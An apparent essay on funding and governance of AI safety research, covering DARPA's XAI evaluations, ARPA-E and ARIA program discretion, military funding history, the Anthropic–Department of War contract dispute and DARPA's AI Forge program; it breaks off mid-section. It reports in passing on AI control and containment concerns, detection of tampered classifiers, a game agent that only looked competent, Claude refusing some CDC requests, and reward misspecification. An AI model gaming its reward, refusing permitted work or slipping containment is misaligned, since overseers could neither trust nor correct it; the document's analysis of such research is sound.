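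The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. With the psychologists' help, it prepared a framework for experiments in which people used a system with full explanations, partial explanations or none. They also used a standard system that could not explain itself. Comparing results with full explanations and with none shows whether the explanations help. Comparing the explainable system with the standard one shows whether a team gave up accuracy to make its system explainable. As in Wayne's speech programs, DARPA wanted a neutral party to measure progress, but a computer could no longer do all the scoring. Each serious test needed human participants, a task and enough time for them to learn it.

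### What the evaluations found

By 2021, the program's studies had involved about 12,700 people. Turek's retrospective slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. But the effort of reading an explanation could make people perform worse. Letting users give the system advice increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

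The finding about wrong answers is the most encouraging for safety, because people most need help when the system is failing. However, the slides give no effect sizes for these lessons. About 85% of the participants took part without supervision, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and may not behave like trained analysts. Users' preference for explanations is also weak evidence that explanations help, as the example of the fluent but empty explanation suggests.

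Some techniques had uses that had little to do with the end user. One method from the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture and corrected some of its mistakes, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. At Carnegie Mellon, people with an explanation tool were better than automated systems alone at spotting classifiers that an attacker had secretly tampered with.

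A team led by Charles River Analytics, a research company, trained an AI player for Amidar, a 1980s video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*). It played well and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. The researchers wanted their software to produce explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on otherwise", but it kept producing nonsense. They eventually suspected that the problem was in the player, not the software. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the player's score collapsed, even if the change made the game no harder. The player had memorized good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general reason for the software to explain.

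The player's score had made it look competent, and the team discovered the weakness only because DARPA was paying it to investigate why the player acted as it did. The researchers then tested other training methods and found similar problems, though some methods did better than others. In another game, players trained with one method succeeded in 90% of new environments after practicing on 10,000 variants, while those trained with the method used for Amidar succeeded in 80%.

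The team's final study tested something close to the problem of handing over control. Volunteers defended a base in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II, and could either control both groups of soldiers themselves or give one to an AI helper. The helper was good in some situations and harmful in others. After seeing explanations, the volunteers understood better when to use it and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. An earlier version had largely failed because the game was too complicated to explain to a non-expert in about an hour. Explanations can therefore help people decide when to rely on a machine, but this study showed that in a small game the researchers had carefully adjusted for the purpose.

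### What lasted after 2021

The name was the program's most visible success. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation "XAI" to a 2004 paper, but cites other researchers who found that it became popular only after DARPA adopted it. The toolkit is still available. The program apparently changed leaders before it ended, since Gunning had designed it but the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) names Turek as its lead.

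The practice of testing systems on people did not last as well. MIT Lincoln Laboratory researchers reviewed more than 18,000 papers on explainable AI and found that people often call a system explainable to humans without having tested it on any. Teams in Gunning's program had to run such tests to meet their milestones, but DARPA had no control over researchers elsewhere, who could adopt the word "explainable" and the algorithms without running the expensive tests.

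### How often managers overrule reviewers

DARPA does not usually collect outside reviews of every proposal, so researchers can't easily compare its managers' choices with what a panel would have chosen. They can make that comparison at ARPA-E, an agency that Congress created in 2007 to apply DARPA's methods to energy. Its program directors serve renewable three-year terms. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that outside experts score every full proposal, but that the law lets the program director recommend lower-scoring ones.

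Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, obtained ARPA-E's internal records of proposals from 2009 to 2015. For most calls, reviewers had scored each proposal from one to five on its potential impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Goldstein and Kearney combined these scores using each call's weights, then compared the projects ARPA-E funded with those it would have funded by following the combined scores. They also interviewed several program directors.

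About half of the projects ARPA-E funded had been "promoted", meaning that the program director chose them despite low scores. A proposal was more likely to win funding if the reviewers disagreed about it, especially if at least one of them championed it. A proposal with scores of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 might therefore beat one with five scores of 4. Reviewers' comments also mattered, and directors seemed to favor proposals that a reviewer had called "creative".

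The promoted projects did as well on average as the others on short-term measures of publications, patents and progress toward the market. This is good evidence that departing from the scores did little harm to the agency's results, at least in the first few years. It does not mean that scores are useless or that any low-scoring proposal would have done as well, because the directors picked the promoted projects from a much larger number of low-scoring ones and had read the applicants' replies to the reviews.

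Short-term measures may miss the agency's main purpose, which is to find the rare project that changes how people produce or use energy. One such project among a hundred promoted could justify all the rest, but it would hardly affect an average taken a few years after the grant. The same problem would arise in AI safety, where a useful method might produce no patent and attract little interest until someone builds a system dangerous enough to need it.

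Research on medical grants makes the result less surprising. According to a review by Goldstein and Kearney, one study found that reviewers' scores explained some of the differences in how much grants later produced, but a second analysis of the same data found that this was true only for the very best proposals. If scores predict little about how proposals in the middle will perform, a funder loses little by letting an expert choose among them.

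### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also gives its program directors wide discretion. One of them, David "davidad" Dalrymple, already had a safety agenda when he arrived. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says he spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is reliable. His program received £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project had raised by February 2026 from a coalition of governments, companies and charities.

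The original aim, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with numerical guarantees. Suppose an AI system designs software to balance an electricity grid. Engineers describe the grid mathematically and specify what must not happen, such as a blackout. The AI then has to supply its design with a proof that, according to the description, the chance of a blackout is below a set limit. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But a proof based on a bad description of the grid could give engineers false confidence.

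Dalrymple planned three areas of work: mathematical tools, AI systems specialized in using them, and applications such as energy and supply chains. An earlier call also invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how society could govern the resulting systems. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected. The program therefore stopped trying to build specialized AI systems and put more effort into tools that any advanced model could use. ARIA later canceled a planned second round of applications in areas such as energy, and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity.

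ARIA explained the second change by saying that events had falsified one of the hypotheses behind the program, that the most dangerous AI models might not become openly available. Restricting how AI is used reduces risk much less if anyone can get a powerful model without the restrictions, but secure software still helps against attackers who use such a model.

In spring 2026, after almost three years, Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before it began, took over. ARIA (2026) announced the change in April. Ammann's revised plan from May, *Safeguarded AI*, keeps the goal of mathematical guarantees but concentrates on the tools and on cybersecurity. A call that closed on July 1 asked teams to build and verify critical software components, or to try to break them.

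Safeguarded AI is a safety program, but its priority differs from that of researchers who want AI to hand over to a human when unsure. ARIA hopes the program will let people use AI safely in areas that now need a human in the loop. If the guarantees are sound, this could be better than asking a tired operator to approve thousands of decisions. But the choice of approach depends heavily on which safety idea the program's director believes in. A different director might have spent the same £59 million on making handovers work.

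### Whether a priority leaves with its sponsor

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that agencies should let talented program officers make funding decisions because this speeds up grants and allows riskier research. DARPA's Explainable AI program is only weak evidence that it speeds up grants. DARPA published the announcement in August 2016 and work began in May 2017, about nine months later, while NSF's normal timeline allows about ten. IFP also notes that NSF has used fast grants for urgent research, such as during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a funder can move quickly without copying DARPA.

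Discretion seems to help more with changing course. Dalrymple could drop a central part of his own program when the evidence no longer supported it. A standards committee would have needed new drafts, comments and votes, and an NSF program officer has much less power to redirect a grant that a university already holds. When AI improves this quickly, a funder that can't change its plans may spend years working on a problem that no longer exists. But some of the harm from this flexibility fell on the researchers who had prepared for the canceled work.

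Discretion also helps unusual ideas, and the ARPA-E evidence for this is fairly strong. About half of the agency's projects might not have been funded under a strict ranking. Explainable AI was not especially unusual by 2016, but its combination of machine learning, psychology and large user studies would have been hard to fit into a single academic panel.

However, an agenda that depends on one person can disappear when that person leaves, and DARPA's history gives some reason to worry about this. As director, Heilmeier mocked the agency as "NSF West" and pushed managers toward quick military applications. A few years after he left, Robert Kahn agreed to run the computing office only if DARPA increased its basic research on computing, and the computing budget grew again. The main change was in who made the decisions, not in the value of the researchers' work.

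The two AI programs fit this worry less well. Explainable AI seems to have continued after its founder stopped running it and ended roughly when DARPA had always planned to end it. Safeguarded AI changed direction while Dalrymple was still running it, and his successor was already part of the team. ARIA defends fixed terms as a way to force directors to cut projects that are not working. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems depended much less on a single manager but also ended, after two planned rounds, so temporary funding is a problem under both systems.

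The more serious weakness of DARPA's model is that a program can end before anyone else has taken responsibility for its goal. Tether's budget wedge was one solution, because it required a military service to promise in advance to continue successful work. That promise would have given a program on handing over control a much better chance of lasting, but only if the Army, Navy or Air Force wanted machines that stop and ask.

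## What military money and military rules ask of AI

Tether's budget wedge gave the Army, Navy and Air Force a say in which research continued. Historians of physics have argued since the 1980s about how much a science changes when the military funds it, and critics of AI research have taken up the same question.

### Forman and Kevles on Cold War physics

In 1987 the historian Paul Forman published "Behind Quantum Electronics", an article on American physics from 1940 to 1960. Around 1950, the defense department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons, supplied nearly all the federal money for university research in the physical sciences. Forman argued that this money changed the physics itself, moving physicists toward techniques and devices that the armed forces could use and away from fundamental questions. Physicists still believed that they chose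 their own problems, but in his view they had largely lost control of their field.

His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. A maser amplifies microwaves with energy stored in atoms or molecules, and the armed forces wanted better radar, communications and clocks. Charles Townes, whose group at Columbia University built the first maser, worked in a military-funded laboratory. In the late 1950s, while he was negotiating an Air Force contract, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organize a conference on the technological uses of such work, so the military was helping to define the field as well as funding experiments in it.

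Daniel Kevles objected in "Cold War and Hot Physics" (1990) that Forman's argument depends on knowing what physics would have become without the military, which nobody knows. Physics is what physicists do, he argued, so a historian can't call one direction the true one and another a diversion. Physicists also helped to write the military's program by sitting on its advisory committees and taking part in studies that proposed new weapons and air defenses. Some military money went to work with little foreseeable military use, such as the university particle accelerators that the Office of Naval Research helped to fund.

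*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), a later article in the history journal *Isis*, tested Forman's claim by examining what physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics had published. The physicists who built military devices were working on fundamental questions at the same time. This is good evidence that devices did not crowd out everything else, but it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the military could still have decided which laboratories grew and what most new students learned. Forman seems more convincing about where physics expanded, and Kevles about how much freedom individual physicists kept.

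### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the defense department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader who sponsored the provision, wanted civilian agencies such as NSF to support other research. A year later Congress weakened the requirement, so that a project needed only a potential relationship to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

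Suppose a mathematician in 1970 wanted to study how a computer could detect that its own estimate was unreliable. Under the first wording, an official would have had to name the military function the work served, whereas the second allowed the official to say that the armed forces use many estimates and might one day want better ones.

ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972, kept funding AI laboratories at universities. But its computing managers had to work harder to justify research on military grounds, and they gradually moved toward projects with visible uses. Some computer scientists left for Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto, where Robert Taylor, a former head of ARPA's computing office, was hiring. NSF began funding some of the research the defense department dropped.

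The amendment can't explain everything people sometimes blame on it. Its strict wording lasted only about a year, and Heilmeier's push for quick applications came in the mid-1970s, under the weaker rule. Xerox also offered good equipment and a lot of freedom, which might have attracted people anyway. The amendment's more lasting effect was probably that officials got used to attaching a military purpose to research, and applicants to supplying one.

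### Seven thousand defense documents

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, looked for such purposes in defense department solicitations from late 2007 to late 2023. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the government's public grants database and kept the 9,292 that came from the department. After discarding non-PDF files, mostly templates and budget forms, they had 7,187 documents on every subject the department funds.

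Nobody could read all of these closely, so the researchers used software to choose among them. A search engine let them filter the documents by keyword, date and agency. A second program grouped nearly identical titles, which revealed calls that the department reissues regularly. A third, called a topic model, sorted passages into 40 themes according to which words tend to occur together. The researchers cited about 35 documents, or 0.5% of the collection.

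The study tracked three recurring funding programs over time: one for university teams, one for individual professors (the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship), and one for social science (Minerva). It also searched DARPA's documents for "AI", which returned 101 results, and discussed those that mentioned battlefield use.

The US Department of Defense defines basic research as a search for knowledge without specific applications in mind. Its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship repeats this definition and asks for "blue sky" ideas, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army program for historically Black colleges asked for research on laser sensing and suggested that it could help artillery find targets. Widder and two colleagues argue that the word "basic" lets researchers avoid thinking about military uses, while the calls reward applicants who describe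 them. Researchers who depend on the money can find these incentives hard to resist. Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the three worked, got 42% of its research funding from the department.

Many calls also contain what the paper terms the "one small problem" move, in which the writer praises a technique and then describes a defect that only more research can fix. In a 2021 call, for instance, the writer credited reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

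Some of these defects are safety problems. In calls from 2017 and 2018, the department complained about the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, and several calls barred applicants from using it. In a 2021 call, the department predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, though it conceded that deep learning offers few guarantees about behavior. By then, it saw this unreliability as a reason to fund more work on deep learning rather than avoid it.

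This could help researchers who want AI to hand over to a human when unsure, because they study this kind of defect. But a 2022 DARPA call on trustworthy autonomy listed faster operations and fewer mental demands on operators among its intended benefits. A machine that often stops to ask slows operations and demands more of operators. A handover proposal would therefore fit the call best if it promised few interruptions, but such a system may fail to ask when it should.

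The paper's broadest claim is that funders and researchers enlist each other. Researchers describe their work in military terms to win grants, and officials describe military problems in terms of techniques fashionable at universities. In successive versions of a 2013 Minerva funding call, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. This mutual influence could support both Forman's and Kevles's views.

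The quotations are good evidence of what the department asked for, but much weaker evidence of what anyone did with the money. Widder and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a study of the contracts awarded would deepen their work. A professor might add a paragraph about battlefields, win the grant and do the research she had already planned. This is plausible because Myers found that, in medicine, targeted calls mostly attract people who already work on something similar.

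The researchers selected the DARPA calls partly because the calls mentioned the battlefield, so this sample can't be used to estimate how common such language is. They also didn't compare the calls with those from civilian funders. NSF's call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems likewise described a promising technology with a serious defect, as most calls for proposals probably do.

A stronger test would trace funding calls to the resulting grants and papers, then compare each researcher's topics before and after the award. The 2006 article on physics did part of this by looking at publications. If the topics barely changed, the calls would mostly be changing how researchers describe their work. If the topics moved toward targeting and surveillance, the case for enlistment would be much stronger.

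### Human judgment and human control

The department also sets rules for its own weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban them, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The exceptions include some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles.

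Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 began promoting in 2013. Its meaning varies, but supporters generally want a person to understand the circumstances of each attack and to be able to intervene in time.

A commander might check that civilians have left a valley, then send 50 drones to destroy missile launchers there during the next two hours. The drones find and attack the launchers without further approval from her. Under the directive, her check for civilians and her choice of place, time and type of target could count as an appropriate level of judgment. A supporter of meaningful human control would ask whether she knew enough about each attack and could have stopped it.

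The US government has defended "appropriate" on the grounds that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. That is a fair point, since nobody can approve each shot against a salvo of missiles that will arrive within seconds. But the word also leaves the department to judge its own compliance. "Meaningful" is not much more precise. Neither word settles whether a drone may fire if it estimates a 60% chance that a truck is a launcher.

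A less famous passage in the directive comes close to a handover rule. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. A commander could therefore include a minimum confidence level among the limits, below which the weapon would have to stop or get operator input, but the directive doesn't require this. The directive also requires the weapon's designers to test it under realistic conditions and reduce the chance of unintended attacks, but it sets no maximum error rate.

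### From ethical principles to "any lawful use"

In February 2020, the department adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, including software that has nothing to do with weapons.

| Principle | What the department committed itself to |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
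| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods and data |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for them |
| Governable | Someone or something can shut off a system that behaves in unintended ways |

The principles began as recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers. For the last principle, the board had asked for "human or automated disengagement" of systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The final version requires only the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, so an off switch for the operator would satisfy it even if the system could never stop by itself. The final version also omits the mention of escalation, although escalating a conflict is one of the more frightening ways military AI could fail.

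By 2026 the department's leaders had different priorities. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memo on January 9 whose section on "Responsible AI" was subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the memo, Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

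This provision restricts suppliers, while Directive 3000.09 restricts the department, so the provision does not repeal the directive. It does make the department's own rules more important, because a supplier that has agreed to any lawful use can't object if the department later loosens the directive, as long as the new use is legal. The department can revise the directive without asking Congress, which would have to pass any change to the law.

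A presidential memo in June added pressure for speed, calling for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of their models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Federal agencies also replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts considered more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The new name might lead operators to trust a system more even though the system is no more reliable.

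### What Anthropic and the department demanded

The "any lawful use" provision led to a public conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

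In fall 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

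Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. Based on training and testing Claude, it believed the model could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

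The department's main reason was that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

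An officer would understandably not want to phone a company during a battle, but Anthropic could not enforce its terms through the software, because it had no access to models running on the department's systems and could not see what people asked them. The two restrictions were promises in a contract, so removing them would not have changed how Claude behaved. Training does affect Claude's behavior, and this had already caused a problem for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests.

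A test could have narrowed the disagreement about weapons. The two sides could have agreed on hidden data, a measure of targeting errors and a threshold above which Claude was not ready, though someone would still have had to choose the threshold. No test could settle the argument about surveillance, which is about what the law should allow.

Anthropic publicly refused the department's terms on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The following day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

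### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two procurement laws that Congress assigned to different courts for review. In early decisions, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

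| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
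| Outcome | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had misused section 3252. She relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael wrote in a four-page memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance". The government first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but later argued mainly that the company might poison a future version. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that it could not punish Anthropic across the government or forbid contractors to deal with it.

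Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to the ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position. He accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

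The D.C. Circuit's majority was more sympathetic to that worry. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department will need new versions. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

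This reasoning could apply well beyond one contract, because a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain orders is also limiting what the product will do. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" should require deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

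The department can test each new version before using it, as Lin noted, and reject one that refuses too much. How much this helps depends on what the tests can find. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If tests can't reveal how a model will behave in an unusual situation, the department has more reason to want a supplier it trusts. But every supplier's models have that problem, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

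Meanwhile, the department was replacing Claude, Vincent reported in September (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision threatened all defense contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

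Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided on the request when he wrote on November 20. The designation under the 2018 law therefore remained in force going into December, and a company that wanted to restrict how the department used its AI risked receiving one too.

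## The AI Forge program, run jointly by DARPA, NSF and NIST

DARPA, an agency of the Department of War, was setting up AI Forge, a program to make AI models like Claude easier to understand and control, while the department was fighting Anthropic in court. DARPA leads the program, NSF co-leads it, and NIST contributes through its AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The program's agenda included getting AI systems to hand over to a human when unsure from the start.

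### From one sentence to 15 challenges

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. One sentence in it directed DARPA to lead a program, with CAISI and NSF, on AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. Roughly, these mean understanding why a model does what it does, keeping its behavior within what people intend, and keeping it working when someone attacks it. Alignment researchers had studied all three for years, but the sentence doesn't use the words "alignment" or "safety". It also put a defense agency in charge before any reviewer or program manager had compared these topics with others.

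The origin of the idea is unclear. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, had urged the government to prioritize research on AI assurance and security in the coming plan, and mentioned DARPA as an agency that could help. Its recommendation may have influenced the plan, or several people in Washington may have had the same idea.

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026, the same month Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the resulting report published in June, eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies agreed on the program's research challenges. The report does not name the companies, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic was among them.

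Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, gave a talk about it at a conference on August 5. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026) lists only NSF and NIST as workshop participants besides the companies and the chief AI officers. Neither he nor the report mentions university researchers, although universities were going to do the work. They also don't mention civil liberties groups, humanitarian organizations or anyone else who might represent the people military AI is used to watch or target. DARPA does refer to "other government stakeholders", so more civilian agencies may have attended. But consensus is easier to reach without the people most likely to object. An ISO working group would at least have had to ask whose interests were concerned.

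### The universities' response

DARPA published the report on June 1, together with a request for information that gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) limited each university to one response of at most eight pages, authorized by its vice president for research, provost or equivalent. Professors could not respond on their own. At the University of Colorado Boulder, for example, the central research office collected information from people on campus and prepared the university's response.

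Along with questions about research, DARPA asked each university whether it could do classified work, which defense companies it had agreements with, and whether it had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen. It told universities not to respond if they would not share intellectual property. Respondents also had to agree to let DARPA show their answers to national security representatives of the AI companies.

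Nearly 130 universities responded, which DARPA took as proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. I think this is weak evidence, because a response took a few pages and put a university on a list for future funding, in a year when university researchers had good reason to worry about NSF's budget. DARPA also asked the universities to rank its three topics, not to suggest others, so the responses can't show what their researchers would have chosen.

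### How AI Forge chooses projects

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the applications. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the program's website, describes the process. Riverside publishes a call, collects short proposals called abstracts and passes them to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and then decides which to fund. Riverside negotiates the contracts, and a year later the teams demonstrate their results to the council. The table compares this with an ordinary NSF grant, using Safe Learning-Enabled Systems for the amounts.

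| | AI Forge, first cycle | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | One team per university, with a letter of endorsement from its administration | Any eligible researcher, though some calls set limits |
| Topic | One of 15 challenges | The topic of the call, or the researcher's own in broad programs |
| What applicants submit | A five-page abstract, then a presentation if invited | A full written proposal |
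| Who decides | The Governing Council, led by DARPA with NSF | A program officer recommends after peer review; a division director concurs |
| Most a project can get | $1.5 million for 12 months | $800,000 over three years or $1.5 million over four |

The limit of one abstract per university gives a university with fifty AI researchers the same number of chances as one with three. This spreads opportunity and keeps the council's workload small, but it also leaves the first round of selection to the universities. An administrator choosing between an established robotics laboratory and a young researcher with an odd idea about deceptive models will probably choose the laboratory. If several teams from one university apply anyway, only the first valid abstract counts, so a badly organized university could have its best proposal excluded because a weaker one arrived earlier. A researcher whose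 own university picks another proposal can still join another university's team, since the rules don't limit this.

At NSF, outside scientists advise on proposals. GovSignals mentions a "technical review" of the abstracts but doesn't specify who carries it out. According to Marge, the AI companies form a scientific advisory board, and a separate board advises on national security. The published steps give neither board a vote on projects, but the companies helped choose the challenges, and the program depends on them for computing power and access to their models.

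A project can receive up to $1.5 million a year, four times as much as the larger Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects could, and computing costs don't count toward the cap. Judging by Myers's figures for medicine, that might be enough to attract people from neighboring fields. But the funding lasts only a year, which is too short to train a doctoral student. This gives a big advantage to teams that already have the staff and software, so the program may mostly pay people for work close to what they were doing before.

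Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign nationals can take part, but they need approval before the pitch stage. Many AI researchers at American universities come from abroad, so this rule keeps some of them from proposing their own ideas. NSF has no general rule of this kind.

### The second cycle and the fourth topic

GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Neither DARPA nor NSF seems to have announced an award, though DARPA had said it expected several a year. The first call has closed, so the council may have chosen teams that are still negotiating their contracts.

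DARPA revises the challenges about every six months, so the list will change at least once during a 12-month project. The second list has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth topic, AI assurance. That topic became public between August 5 and October 23, 2026. Marge's August 5 slides had only three topics, as did GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, published after the first call closed. GovSignals' later page, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists all four and gives October 23 as the date for a new schedule. By then CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

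| Topic | Subjects of the first list | Subjects of the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of a model's behavior; failures after many steps; automated explanations; AI agents; evaluating AI for science | Predicting failures; establishing what caused them |
| Control | Steerable models; records of a system's origins; containment; correction during use; tests that predict performance | Keeping agents within authorized bounds; steerability when objectives change; AI that does research on its own |
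| Adversarial robustness | Corrupted training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; benchmarks | Withstanding adaptive attackers; staying secure and available after an attack |
| Assurance | None | Verifying science beyond human expertise; justifying trust in a system over time |

Assurance is largely a new label for challenges in the first list. The challenge on verifying AI-generated science was under interpretability there, and the one on justifying trust looks much like the earlier challenge on tests that predict performance. The more interesting addition is a challenge on controlling AI that does research on its own. In the first list, DARPA devoted a challenge to checking the results of such systems but mentioned controlling them only as an example in the challenge on containment. Alignment researchers worry about such systems because an AI that helps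 build its successor could pass on its faults or speed up development beyond what people can check.

Revising the challenges every six months suits a fast-changing field. But a team whose proposal on automated explanations failed in the first cycle may no longer find a challenge that fits it.

### What DARPA kept from alignment research

Parts of the first report read like work from an alignment laboratory. DARPA writes that many AI failures are "failures of intent" rather than ordinary software bugs, and divides them into two kinds.

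Goal misspecification occurs when developers reward the wrong thing. For example, if they train software to find threats in satellite pictures and give it a point for every threat it reports, it may learn to report nearly everything as a threat.

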